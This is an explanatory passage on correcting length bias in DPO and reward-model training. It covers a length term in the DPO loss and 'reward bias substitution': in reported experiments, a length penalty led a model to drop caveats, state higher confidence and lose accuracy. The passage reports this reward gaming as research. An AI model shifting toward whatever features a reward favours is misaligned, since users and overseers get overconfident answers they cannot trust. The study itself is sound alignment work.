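A researcher can also leave the pairs as they are and correct for length during training. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, add one term to the DPO loss:

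−log σ( m + α(|y⁺| − |y⁻|) )

Here m is the expression inside σ in the ordinary DPO loss, the bars stand for length in tokens, and α sets the strength of the correction. If the rewarded response is longer, the new term already accounts for part of the preference, so the model has less to learn from the pair than it would if the rewarded response were shorter.

At the start of training, m is zero, and ordinary DPO gives every pair's gradient a weight of 0.5. With the correction at α = 0.01, the weight is σ(−1) = 0.27 when the rewarded response is 100 tokens longer and σ(1) = 0.73 when it is 100 tokens shorter. If the rewarded response is longer in 700 pairs and shorter in 300, the total weights are about 188 and 219, instead of 350 and 150. The correction has roughly the same effect as balancing, but it keeps every pair and accounts for the size of each length gap.

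Park and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF, where the chosen responses are only about four tokens longer on average. Ordinary DPO still almost doubled the length of the model's answers within the first tenth of an epoch. With the length term, answers stayed close to their original length. Win rates, as judged by GPT-4, were close to 20% higher than those of ordinary DPO models with answers of similar length. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) proposes a different change to the loss and reports answers 10–40% shorter, with better overall performance.

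The rewards implied by the trained models had almost no correlation with length on the dataset's responses, but length explained 30–46% of the variation in reward on answers the models wrote. A test on held-out pairs would therefore have missed most of this bias. Park and colleagues also note that their method needs an explicit formula for whatever it corrects, which is easy to write for length but hard for something like tone.

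### Does correcting one bias create another?

Lamparth and colleagues argue that removing a feature from the reward doesn't remove the pressure to score well. A reward model may favour several features that tend to accompany quality. If one of them no longer raises the score, training pushes the language model towards the others, an outcome they call reward bias substitution. For example, suppose a reward model gives higher scores to both long answers and confident ones. Adding a length penalty then encourages the language model to drop caveats, which makes its answers shorter and also makes them sound more certain.

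This result comes from the main experiment, in which Llama 3.2 3B was trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, to write answers that a reward model scored highly. Some runs subtracted a penalty from the score for every 100 tokens.

| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model states | 0.80 | 0.84 |
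| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU did not change, and neither did the model's tendency to give in when a user objects. Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the damage, not the reinforcement learning. This result is awkward for anyone who corrects an honesty subset for length, because the model's responses became shorter but also, in an important respect, less honest about what it knew.

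Lamparth and colleagues sort the possible outcomes of a correction by what happens to true quality and to other unwanted features.

| | Other unwanted features stay the same | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Quality rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Quality falls | Overcorrection | Substitution |

They then prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish these four outcomes, even if the true quality of every response is known. The proof uses four cases that have the same reward model, correction and test responses, and differ only in the language model that goes into training. Every benchmark of the reward model therefore gives the same result in all four cases, although each case has a different outcome.

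Existing methods have this problem in practice. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a published correction that reduced the average correlation between reward and length across all prompts from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, four leading reward models now favoured shorter answers, and three of them had a stronger length preference than before. When one of the corrected reward models picked the best of several answers to mathematics problems, accuracy fell by 3.6 points. None of 30 published works on correcting biases reported enough evidence to rule out substitution. Reber and colleagues had earlier noticed a possible case in a reward model whose developers had tried to remove its length bias. The model had improved less than it seemed to and may have started to penalise complexity.

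Lamparth and colleagues propose testing corrections on what the trained language model writes. They recommend measuring true quality and at least length, confidence and sycophancy before and after the correction, and repeating the test with at least two different starting models. Researchers should also report whether the correction changes the overall scale of the rewards, because doubling all rewards has the same effect as halving β. Lamparth and colleagues prove that measurements of this kind are enough to distinguish the four outcomes for the measured features, but a bias that moves to an unmeasured feature will still go unnoticed.

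The length-penalty experiment used one small language model and one reward model, and its results may have another explanation. Shorter answers leave less room to work towards a fact, which could lower accuracy on open questions without any shift towards confidence. A length penalty also applies to every extra word, including those in a useful caveat, whereas balancing the pairs only stops length from predicting which response wins. Substitution may therefore be milder with balanced or rewritten pairs, but nobody has tested this on value-specific subsets. A suitable test would train one model on the original honesty subset, one on the balanced version and one on a random control, then compare their answers for accuracy, stated confidence, refusals, agreement with mistaken users, length and honesty.
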